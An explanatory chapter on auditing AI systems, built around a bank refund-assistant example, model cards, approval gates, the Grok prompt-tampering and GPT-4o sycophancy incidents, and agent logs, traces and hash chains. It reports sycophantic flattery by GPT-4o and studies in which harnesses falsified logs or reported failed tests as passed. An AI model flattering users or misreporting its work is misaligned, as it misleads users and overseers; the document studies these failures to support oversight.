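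### Model cards and system cards

AI developers have their own design documents, such as the model card, a summary that a developer publishes with a model. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a model card covers the model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations, while a data card covers where a dataset came from, how its makers collected it and how representative it is. A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and can be far longer than a model card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports on tests by several outside organisations.

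These documents usually describe a system as it was on the day of release. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) observe in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers rarely update them after retraining a model or changing its safety measures. If the bank's supplier published a card in January and retrained the model in March, the card would be little help in explaining a refund in April.

Many cards are also incomplete. The latest large measurement is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which covers the 97,940 models that had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each model, a free tool read the page and files and filled in a bill of materials, a standard form meant to work like a food ingredient list. On average, the tool could fill in only 19.5% of the form's model-card section.

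| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Type of tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces for the model) | 61.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

As with Git, the best-covered items are mostly ones that software can copy from a file. The last row shows why counting filled fields is not enough. Nearly every form had text in the description field, but in all except 211 it was a placeholder.

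These figures probably make the cards look worse than they are. The tool found no intended use or evaluation metric for any model, which is hard to believe. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of them. They also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that looks for particular headings will miss a lot. The tool may also have produced some of the placeholder descriptions. The low figures are therefore better evidence that a machine can extract little from the cards than that developers left information out.

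Measurements of the largest companies have a similar problem, because a company can look very open or very secretive depending on which questions a researcher asks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although part of the drop may be due to new questions and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. In the same month, however, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%. They gave the most weight to safety tests and severe risks, and used language models to judge whether public documents covered each topic in detail. The index includes much more about training data, computing power and how people use the model.

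Few of the questions in either set are about reasons. Of the index's 34 questions about how a company built its model, two ask for a purpose: why the company generated artificial training data, and why it used each method of processing data. None asks which alternatives the company rejected. A company could therefore score very high while explaining few of its design decisions.

A company with a low score may still have internal records, because the index covers only what companies make public. Companies can also stop disclosing information they once published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. An outside auditor who expects to need such information later should keep a copy.

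### Training logbooks

A log kept during training can preserve reasons that are missing from the model card. The best-known example is the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They later made the logbook public.

*OPT* (2022), the paper about the model, gives an idea of how many decisions the engineers had to make during training. They used 992 graphics processors, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. At times the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, rose sharply instead. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The learning rates they used therefore reflect these repairs as well as the original plan.

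Early in training, the engineers lowered a setting called gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. Gradient clipping caps the size of the correction that the model receives from any one batch of data, so that an unusual batch cannot disrupt training. In a configuration file, this would be a single changed number, like Keller's edit to the refund limit. But the paper also records that the engineers kept the new value because they had noticed it made training more stable, and it refers readers to the logbook for the details.

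The paper therefore records why the setting was needed and some of the evidence for it. Its brief explanation gives no reason for choosing 0.3 in particular, and a single training run cannot show whether the model would have stabilized anyway. Still, a reader can learn more from the paper than from a model card that listed only the final setting.

Parnas and Clements wanted tidy documents and criticised "stream of consciousness" documentation, in which writers put down each fact when it occurs to them and readers cannot find anything later. A logbook has this fault, so it makes a poor manual. But its rough notes are stronger evidence of whether a reason is genuine than a tidy document is, because the engineers wrote them before they knew how the training run would end. An organisation that has the resources should keep both, with references from the tidy document to the notes.

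The Allen Institute for AI publishes training logs for its OLMo models, along with the data, the code and copies of the models saved at different stages of training. Outsiders can use these to check what happened to the loss after the team changed a setting, but they can't learn from the measurements alone why the team changed it.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, comes closer to recording the reason. Before each experiment, its researchers open a public GitHub issue and describe what they want to find out. If they later changed the stated aim to fit the results, the change would leave a trace. The bank could do the same with its prompts. Before raising the limit, Keller could have opened an issue with the aim, the options and the planned trial on 200 old claims, then added the result.

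## What does an approval prove about a change?

An approval entry proves that an account accepted a particular version of a change at a particular time. It doesn't prove that the approver was entitled to accept the change, examined it properly or was right to let it through, although people often infer all three. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In spring 2025, xAI and OpenAI both had to explain publicly what had gone wrong with changes to their chatbots. At xAI, someone had bypassed the approval step. OpenAI withdrew its change within days even though it had gone through the usual checks.

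### What Brandt's approval shows

The approval entry for the refund limit names J. Brandt. This is better evidence of identity than the author field of a commit, because a review platform normally makes people log in before they can approve a change. But the login identifies only the account. Someone else might have used Brandt's unlocked laptop, or Brandt might have let a coding agent use the account.

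The platform may also have checked that Brandt had permission to approve the change. This check usually compares the account with a list of people who may approve changes to certain files. The refund limit is in one of the assistant's files, so the software would have let Brandt approve a fivefold increase in what the assistant can pay out. A reader would need a different document, such as a list of who may authorise which payments, to learn whether Brandt had any authority over the bank's money.

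The entry shows almost nothing about how carefully Brandt checked the change. The "OK" would look the same whether Brandt only read the edited line, which takes a few seconds, or also looked up the refund policy and asked whether anyone had tried 500 euros on old claims. Finding out whether the new limit was a good idea would have required those extra steps.

### Legitimacy needs every condition to hold

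Even a careful approver with the right permissions can approve a change that should not have gone ahead. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) treats legitimacy as a list of conditions that must all hold, and leaves each field to define its own list. To be legitimate, a change to an AI system needs the three familiar conditions of authority, proper procedure and a permitted purpose. It also needs evidence, meaning that the people who decided knew enough to make the decision.

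If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, then:

```
legitimate = authority × procedure × purpose × evidence
```

A single zero makes the whole product zero. But in a points system where each condition is worth 25 points and the pass mark is 75, a change that nobody had the authority to make could still pass. Lavi proves that weighted scores cannot in general replace a list of required conditions. The exception is when the pass mark is so high that missing any one condition means failing, which makes the score equivalent to the list.

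In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI system proposes to suspend a user. The account has attracted repeated warnings, the system's confidence score is very high, and the platform's policy allows suspension. But nobody has checked whether the warnings came from a hacked device or from users who agreed to report the same person. More warnings of the same kind would raise the score without showing where the warnings came from. Lavi would have the system wait, ask for information or pass the case to a person.

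The model is less useful for deciding how much evidence is enough, because it treats every condition as a yes or no. Somebody has to set that threshold in advance. Suppose the bank had run its trial and the assistant had decided 196 of 200 old claims correctly. Keller might have found that convincing, but the head of payments might have pointed out that four wrong refunds of up to 500 euros could cost 2,000 euros for every 200 claims.

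| Condition | What a reader would need | What the bank's approval entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A delegation that covered refund limits and was in force on 3 March | A name |
| Procedure | The bank's rules for such changes, and a record of each step | One approval, with its time |
| Purpose | The reason for the higher limit | "OK" |
| Evidence | The test results and policies that Brandt had seen | "none" |

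An ordinary approval entry therefore records part of the procedure and very little else. Requiring Brandt to give a reason would not have helped if he could type "OK" in the field.

The entry also doesn't record when the approval expires. If the higher limit was meant to last only two weeks, Brandt's approval was valid on 3 March but no longer valid on 2 April, and no new entry would show that it had expired.

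### What a silent review means

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the reasons for these decisions from the traces that people and programs had left on GitHub. They read 717 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects, which had rejected 353 and merged 364. Two annotators independently classified each pull request using its comments, automatic test results and any later commits.

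| Outcome | What the annotators found | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | A technical failure, such as a failing test | 126 (35.7%) |
| | Another cause, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 (31.2%) |
| | No observable reason | 117 (33.1%) |
| Merged (364) | The agent revised its work after feedback | 28 (7.7%) |
| | A reviewer added commits before the merge | 28 (7.7%) |
| | No visible feedback loop | 288 (79.1%) |
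| | Too little evidence to tell | 20 (5.5%) |

The 79.1% can include changes that someone checked. A reviewer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and approves the change leaves no feedback loop, just like a reviewer who reads nothing. People also discuss changes in places that GitHub does not record, such as a video call.

OpenAI's Codex wrote 165 of the 288 merged requests that had no feedback loop. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median Codex pull request went from opening to a final decision in 0.02 hours, or about a minute. That is too little time to review a large change properly, but Codex's changes tended to be small, and some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request. GitHub's record does not show which developers did so and which merged Codex's work unread.

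A review with a lot of activity can be just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues describe a pull request from GitHub Copilot that went through extensive discussion, several commits and several test runs before a Microsoft project closed it without merging. They give it as an example of how much the final status leaves out about a decision.

The unexplained third of the rejections does not prove carelessness either. Maintainers may have had good reasons for closing those requests and not written them down. Peralta and colleagues put these cases in a separate category instead of guessing, which is also the right approach for an auditor. An organisation that wants credit for careful reviews has to keep some record of them, such as a note of what the reviewer tested.

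### How often people review changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the developers reached it in ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

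| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Among pull requests that received human review, the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 44% to about 31%. So an approval at this company became weaker evidence that somebody had thought about the change.

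Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. The AI reviewers may have caught the serious mistakes, or people may have learned which changes they could safely approve without close review. The mistakes may also not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

People at this company reviewed AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. After the target took effect, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other requests of similar size from the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The pressure on reviewers came mainly from the number of requests.

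In open-source projects, how much review researchers find for agents' pull requests depends heavily on how they count. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of these requests and found that 61.4% had no recorded review and only 15.9% had any sign of human participation. Watanabe and colleagues studied the same requests and found reviewer comments on 7,408, or 22%.

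The difference probably comes from what each group counted. Watanabe and colleagues combined three tables of comments and reviews. Duma and colleagues report 39,122 comments, exactly the number in one of those tables, so they seem to have left out formal reviews and comments on particular lines. They also counted a pull request as unreviewed if someone had approved it without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this rule would have missed the human approval on about half of all pull requests.

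Where the same projects had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's, so low figures don't mean that projects are especially lax with agents. But about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's requests. Such an instruction shows that a person was present, but not that they had evaluated the change.

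These snapshots are also going out of date quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked projects over time and found that the share of agents' merged requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for people's requests.

But 40.1% of agents' requests were reviewed only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for people's requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. An organisation that requires two people for a change should count the developer as the author. If Keller had told an agent to raise the refund limit and then approved the agent's pull request, the record would contain two names, but only one person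 would have considered the change.

### Grok: a change without approval

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within hours. More than a day after the incident, xAI posted an explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full.

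xAI was fairly precise about the time. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. (California was on daylight saving time, so even this leaves an hour's doubt.) The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it violated xAI's policies and values. The company already had a review process for changes to prompts, and someone had "circumvented" it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said it had reversed the change.

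The public learned much less about who wrote the change. xAI gave no name or job title. It did promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee had done so. Grok also generated a reply to a user saying that "some rogue employee" was responsible. That reply is not independent evidence, because a chatbot can generate a plausible story from the company's statement without any information about the investigation.

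xAI said nothing about the motive. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all still possible. The company also did not publish the text of the instruction or explain how its author had avoided review. That last omission makes it hard to judge the remedy. If the author could edit the live prompt directly, xAI needed a technical barrier. If a colleague had waved the change through, the barrier was already there and a second one might fail in the same way.

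An earlier incident left different gaps. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". That time the public had the wording and a description of the author, because users could read the prompt.

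By xAI's account, the change in May failed the conditions of authority, procedure and purpose. Outsiders cannot check any of this. Whether a change is unauthorised depends on who made it, and xAI did not say who that was. A bad instruction from someone entitled to decide how Grok answers political questions would have been a different kind of failure. Platformer also reported that someone deleted many of Grok's replies, which removed some of the public evidence.

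xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. A public version history would let outsiders see what changed and when, provided it was complete. It did not stay complete for long: in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison could not find in it a line that xAI had blamed for another incident.

### GPT-4o: an approval that missed the problem

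OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

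OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed. The company used four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
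| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |

Before the release, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release checks, none of which measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it either, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style.

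OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

OpenAI made the error Lavi warns about when it let good results on some questions compensate for a missing answer to another. The good results were also less independent than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of rating among its measures, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on it.

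The decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects notes that models often feel odd during development, and estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release. If testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, ignoring them again would have been more understandable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account leaves out what testers thought of the others.

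It also doesn't name who made the decision or quote the testers' notes. OpenAI wrote it after the outcome was known, so the testers' vague unease may have seemed more like a warning by then than it did in April. Still, a company has little reason to invent an admission that it overruled its own experts, so this part of the account is probably reliable. The technical cause is less settled. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, while OpenAI's account focuses on training, and both could have contributed.

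As far as outsiders can tell, the update met the conditions of authority, procedure and purpose, and failed only on evidence. An approval entry with all the test results attached would have looked exemplary, far better than Brandt's "OK". An auditor would have found the gap only by comparing the list of tests with the Model Spec and noticing that one of the Spec's rules had no test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B test looks good. In Lavi's terms, it changed behaviour from something that counted towards a score into a condition for release.

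### What approval gates are good for

Neither case is a good argument for abolishing gates. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes between a system whose decisions people can override and one that cannot take certain actions until a person agrees. If the bank's staff could only override the assistant, they would have to recover the 450 euros from the customer, whereas a gate for large refunds would have kept the money in the bank.

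Seck tested this idea on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to cover medical treatment. Two ordinary AI agents each made five or six wrong decisions that would have taken effect without alerting a human reviewer. Seck's system made no such silent errors because it sent its mistakes to human review first. The test is very small, and it does not show whether a busy reviewer would have noticed what was wrong.

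There is weak evidence that human reviewers make a difference to agents' pull requests. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, reports that projects merged 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed and 45.2% of those that only AI programs had reviewed. Human review may have improved the first group, but maintainers may also have chosen to review changes they already wanted. A high merge rate also doesn't show that the reviewers were strict.

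Gates probably also deter careless or doubtful changes, because a developer who expects a colleague to read a change may prepare it more carefully or drop the idea. Nobody can measure this effect from pull requests alone, because a change that is never submitted leaves no record.

The name on an approval is useful even when the entry gives no reasons, because the bank can ask that person for them. Reviewers also care who is responsible for a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who were more willing to review an AI-written change if it came with a reason, proof of testing and an identifiable person who would look after it once it was merged. Without these, reviewers have to do the missing work themselves or approve something they do not understand.

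A gate also gives someone a chance to say no. OpenAI made the wrong choice at its gate, but because it had made a choice, it could later identify what it had weighed badly and change the rule. xAI could call the edit to Grok's prompt a violation only because it already required a review of such edits.

The bank could make its approval gate more useful by requiring two approvals for any change that affects spending, one from someone who understands the assistant and one from someone with authority over refunds. The platform could check the second approver's name against the bank's list of delegated powers and store a copy of the relevant entry. The approvers would also need to link to the test results they relied on.

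Such a gate needs an emergency route. OpenAI's repair of 27 April was a late-night edit to a live prompt, and waiting for a full review would have left users with the faulty model for longer. The bank could let one person make urgent edits and have the software undo them after 24 hours unless someone with the right authority confirms them. If Keller had raised the limit alone under that rule, it would have gone back to 100 euros on 4 March.

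## What can be reconstructed from the logs of a running AI system?

An organisation can reconstruct most of what its AI system did in a given case if it saved the right data at the time. Rerunning the request later often cannot fill the gaps, because the model may give a different answer or no longer be available. Even when an agent's log is detailed, it is usually written by the same software that runs the agent, so a reader has no independent record of events.

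### From log lines to traces

A typical log of a language-model application records each call to the model, with the time, an identifier for the user or session, the model's name, the prompt, the output and usually the cost or duration. If the model can use tools, the log also lists each tool call with its arguments and result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 approaches to logging agents and found that they commonly recorded inputs, outputs and timings. Fewer recorded the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions, because software cannot simply copy these from the messages that pass through it.

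A trace links the entries that belong to one task. Each step, called a span, has its own number and the number of the step that started it. If the bank had used tracing, its record of the disputed refund might have looked like this:

```
trace t-88f1, customer C-20817, 2 April 2026

span  parent  start     step
1     -       10:13:51  handle customer message
2     1       10:13:51  model call
3     1       10:13:55  tool call: get_charges
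4     1       10:13:57  tool call: search_documents
5     1       10:13:58  model call
6     1       10:14:07  tool call: issue_refund, 450 euros, paid
7     6       10:14:07  limit check: permitted
```

The bank would now know that the assistant looked up the charges and searched the bank's documents before it paid. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did, not what it relied on. The search may have returned the written policy with its limit of 100 euros, but the trace would not show whether the policy influenced the second model call.

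The trace also lacks the list of charges that the assistant received. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that merely appear in a log from actions that a reader can recover along with their arguments and results. They also found that current traces rarely show retries and approvals as separate steps. Suppose the assistant had first tried to refund 600 euros, the limit check had blocked it, and the assistant had then tried 450. In a log that kept only successful calls, this would look like an ordinary refund.

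### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The fingerprints in a hash chain come from this formula:

```
h(i) = SHA-256( record(i) + h(i-1) )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and the plus sign means joining two texts end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word such as "GENESIS". Here are three refunds, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

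```
record  time   customer  euros  previous  own
1       09:40  C-11302   60     GENESIS   a41c
2       10:14  C-20817   450    a41c      7be2
3       10:31  C-15540   85     7be2      03d9
```

Suppose someone changes 450 to 45 in record 2. An auditor who recomputes that record's fingerprint gets e650, but the log contains 7be2. The editor could replace 7be2 with e650, but then record 3 would have the wrong previous fingerprint. Correcting that would change record 3's own fingerprint, so the editor would have to rewrite every later record as well.

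As with a Git history, someone who controls the log can recompute the whole chain, and an auditor can detect this only with a fingerprint that someone else has kept. The auditor also needs such a fingerprint to detect deletion of the newest entries, since records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without record 3. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying a chain also rules out such truncation, but this is true only if the auditor knows what the last fingerprint should be. The bank should therefore regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service.

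### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects log entries only after they are written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by changing the harness of aider, a coding agent. The harness is the program that calls the tools and writes the log. The changed version kept a hash chain but left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

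Zhao and colleagues prove that no seal on an agent's own log can reveal an action the agent never logged. If the bank's assistant made a forbidden refund without logging it, the log and its fingerprints would be the same as if the refund had never happened.

The claim "every refund was within the limit" is therefore easier to disprove than to confirm. A single confirmed refund above the limit disproves it. To confirm it, the bank needs a record that includes every refund and that the assistant does not write, such as the payment system's ledger. The bank should look for payments without a log entry and log entries without a payment.

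Even then, the bank may not know who made an unlogged payment. In one of Zhao and colleagues' constructed examples, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The fourth may have come from a person using the same account, so an agent that can spend money should have an account that nobody else uses.

### How complete are agents' logs in practice?

In the most direct measurement so far, Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Just three kept a log that the software could only add to. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

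The researchers then had five harnesses work on 14 programming tasks while a separate program recorded what passed between harness and model. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

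Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 (9%) would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The study covers only coding agents on tasks of up to seven minutes, so the 9% figure is not an estimate for a bank's customer assistant. More generally, software can lose part of a record without anyone intending it, and the result can still look orderly.

Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. When the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

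An automatic comparison with the outside ledger did much better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The ledger also tracked the programs that the agent started, which proved necessary in 14 further runs. In these, the researchers rigged a harness to report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the log. The log therefore matched the messages to the model, but the test program's exit code revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

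### What the bank needs to rebuild the refund

A complete and truthful list of steps is not enough to repeat the decision. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, whose main example is also an agent that handles refund disputes, explain that a model call is repeated only if the model receives the same context under the same conditions. For the refund of 2 April, the bank would need the following:

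| Item | Why the current version may differ |
|---|---|
| The final prompt | The application assembles a new one for every call from the system prompt, the conversation, memory, documents and tool descriptions |
| The retrieved documents | A clerk may have corrected the table of charges since |
| The assistant's memory | The assistant may have overwritten its notes about the customer |
| The exact model | The supplier may have changed the model without changing its name |
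| The sampling settings | They control how much the output varies |
| The filter settings | A filter may have removed part of a message or blocked an answer |

The most reliable approach is to save the final prompt exactly as the application sent it, because it contains the passages and memories that the model received. Saving only the version numbers of the parts takes less space, but the bank would have to find every part again and assemble them with the same software. The version numbers are still worth adding, because the bank can use them to check whether a passage came from an outdated document or whether the search missed a newer one.

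The bank's actual log line does not identify the prompt, and the commit history does not show when the new limit reached customers or whether it was still live on 2 April. The bank needs a record of deployments to establish that.

### The model behind the name

Companies often rent a model from a supplier and refer to it by name in each request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model behind a name stays the same. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each service returned probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). These fluctuate a little from request to request, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of the services.

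Some of these may have been changes to hardware or software rather than to the model, since the method cannot distinguish between them. The method also works only with services that reveal probabilities, as 23% of those on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. The bank could run these checks itself and add the results to its log. If the probabilities had shifted in late March, the bank would know to ask its supplier what had changed.

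### Why the same request can get a different answer

Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same prompt. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

```
p(i) = exp( z(i) / T ) / sum over all j of exp( z(j) / T )
```

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's simplified example, a support agent chooses between four actions:

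| Action | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 63.7% | 86.9% |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent would do something other than look up the order in more than a third of reruns. The runs can then diverge further, because each action affects the information the agent receives next.

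The random choice is the easier part to control. Computers generate the random numbers for it by a fixed procedure from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices if everything else is equal. Alternatively, the software can always pick the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero.

The probabilities themselves can still vary because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and *BlockLock* (2026) explains that the other requests in the batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one comes first, which could affect a customer's refund. Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab, a company that considers varying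 server load the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers.

Engineers can prevent this, but it takes more computing time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. This added about 61.5% to the computing time, and another team later reduced that increase to about 34%. *BlockLock* instead fixes the size of the batches and protects only the requests that need it. A bank could use these methods for decisions about money if it runs its own model, but would depend on its supplier if it rents one.

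Where an output can be reproduced exactly, doing so is also a good test of the log. If the saved prompt and settings produce exactly the recorded output, the bank has probably saved everything that mattered; if not, something is missing or wrong.

Inexact reruns can still help the bank estimate how likely the refund was. It could run the saved prompt 100 times with a dummy payment tool. If the assistant refunds the 450 euros in 95 of the runs, the cause probably lies in the instructions or data, and other customers may have received similar refunds. If it does so in only three, the bank was unlucky on 2 April, although it had still accepted that risk. In either case, the bank would not learn why the assistant paid on that occasion.

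Once the supplier retires the model, the bank cannot run even this test. It could test the successor, but the result would be evidence only about that model. If the bank uses a model with public weights, it can keep a copy, along with the software that runs it. Otherwise it has only the records it saved. Researchers have the same problem, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks those who study commercial tools to publish their full interaction logs unless these are confidential. When a supplier announces a retirement date, the bank should run any tests it needs for its open disputes before then.

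### The LLM audit trail

A trace covers one task, but the cause of a problem may lie weeks earlier. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 covers a model's whole life:

| Stage | Examples of entries |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the training data, decision to release the model |
| Choice of a base model | Version, restrictions on its use, who is responsible for it |
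| Adaptation and evaluation | Training runs, versions of prompts and tools, test results |
| Deployment | When and where a version went live, its settings, who can reverse the change |
| Monitoring | Use, triggered filters, incidents and repairs |

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small add-ons to existing training and deployment tools send entries in a common format. The storage layer links the entries in a hash chain. In the third layer, auditors check the chain, pick out the entries for one model or deployment, and export them. Companies that don't want to share their logs can give each other signed references to particular entries, so a bank could link its own trail to its supplier's.

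People's decisions are separate entries in the same chain. Besides approvals, there are attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact such as the licence of a dataset, and risk waivers, which permit an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose. A waiver would have suited the bank's situation if the head of payments had ordered the higher limit:

```
type        risk waiver
time        3 March 2026, 16:20
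owner       head of payments
applies to  refund-assistant
rationale   more refund claims than staff can handle since the card outage
conditions  refunds up to 500 euros, until 17 March 2026
references  trial on 200 old claims
```

Because the end date is always recorded in the same place, a program could compare it with the live settings and warn someone on 18 March. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that individual industries could add their own rules, such as requiring a matching approval before any deployment.

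Two invented cases illustrate the idea. One is the bank's mortgage assistant described earlier. In the other, a health system uses an assistant to draft notes after patients' visits, and months later staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. The audit trail would show which version of the assistant and which templates were used at each visit, and who approved the assistant's wider use. Investigators would still have to read the patients' records to find out whether the drafts had caused the delays.

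Ojewale and colleagues have written a small software library that implements part of the design, but they leave the question of how auditors would use such a trail to future research. Nian and colleagues also object that the trail follows the life of a model rather than the work of an agent. It has entry types for training runs and deployments but none for tool calls, retries or tasks that one agent passes to another. The bank would therefore need both the audit trail, to show how the limit came to be 500 euros, and a trace, to show how the assistant came to pay 450.

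### How much to keep

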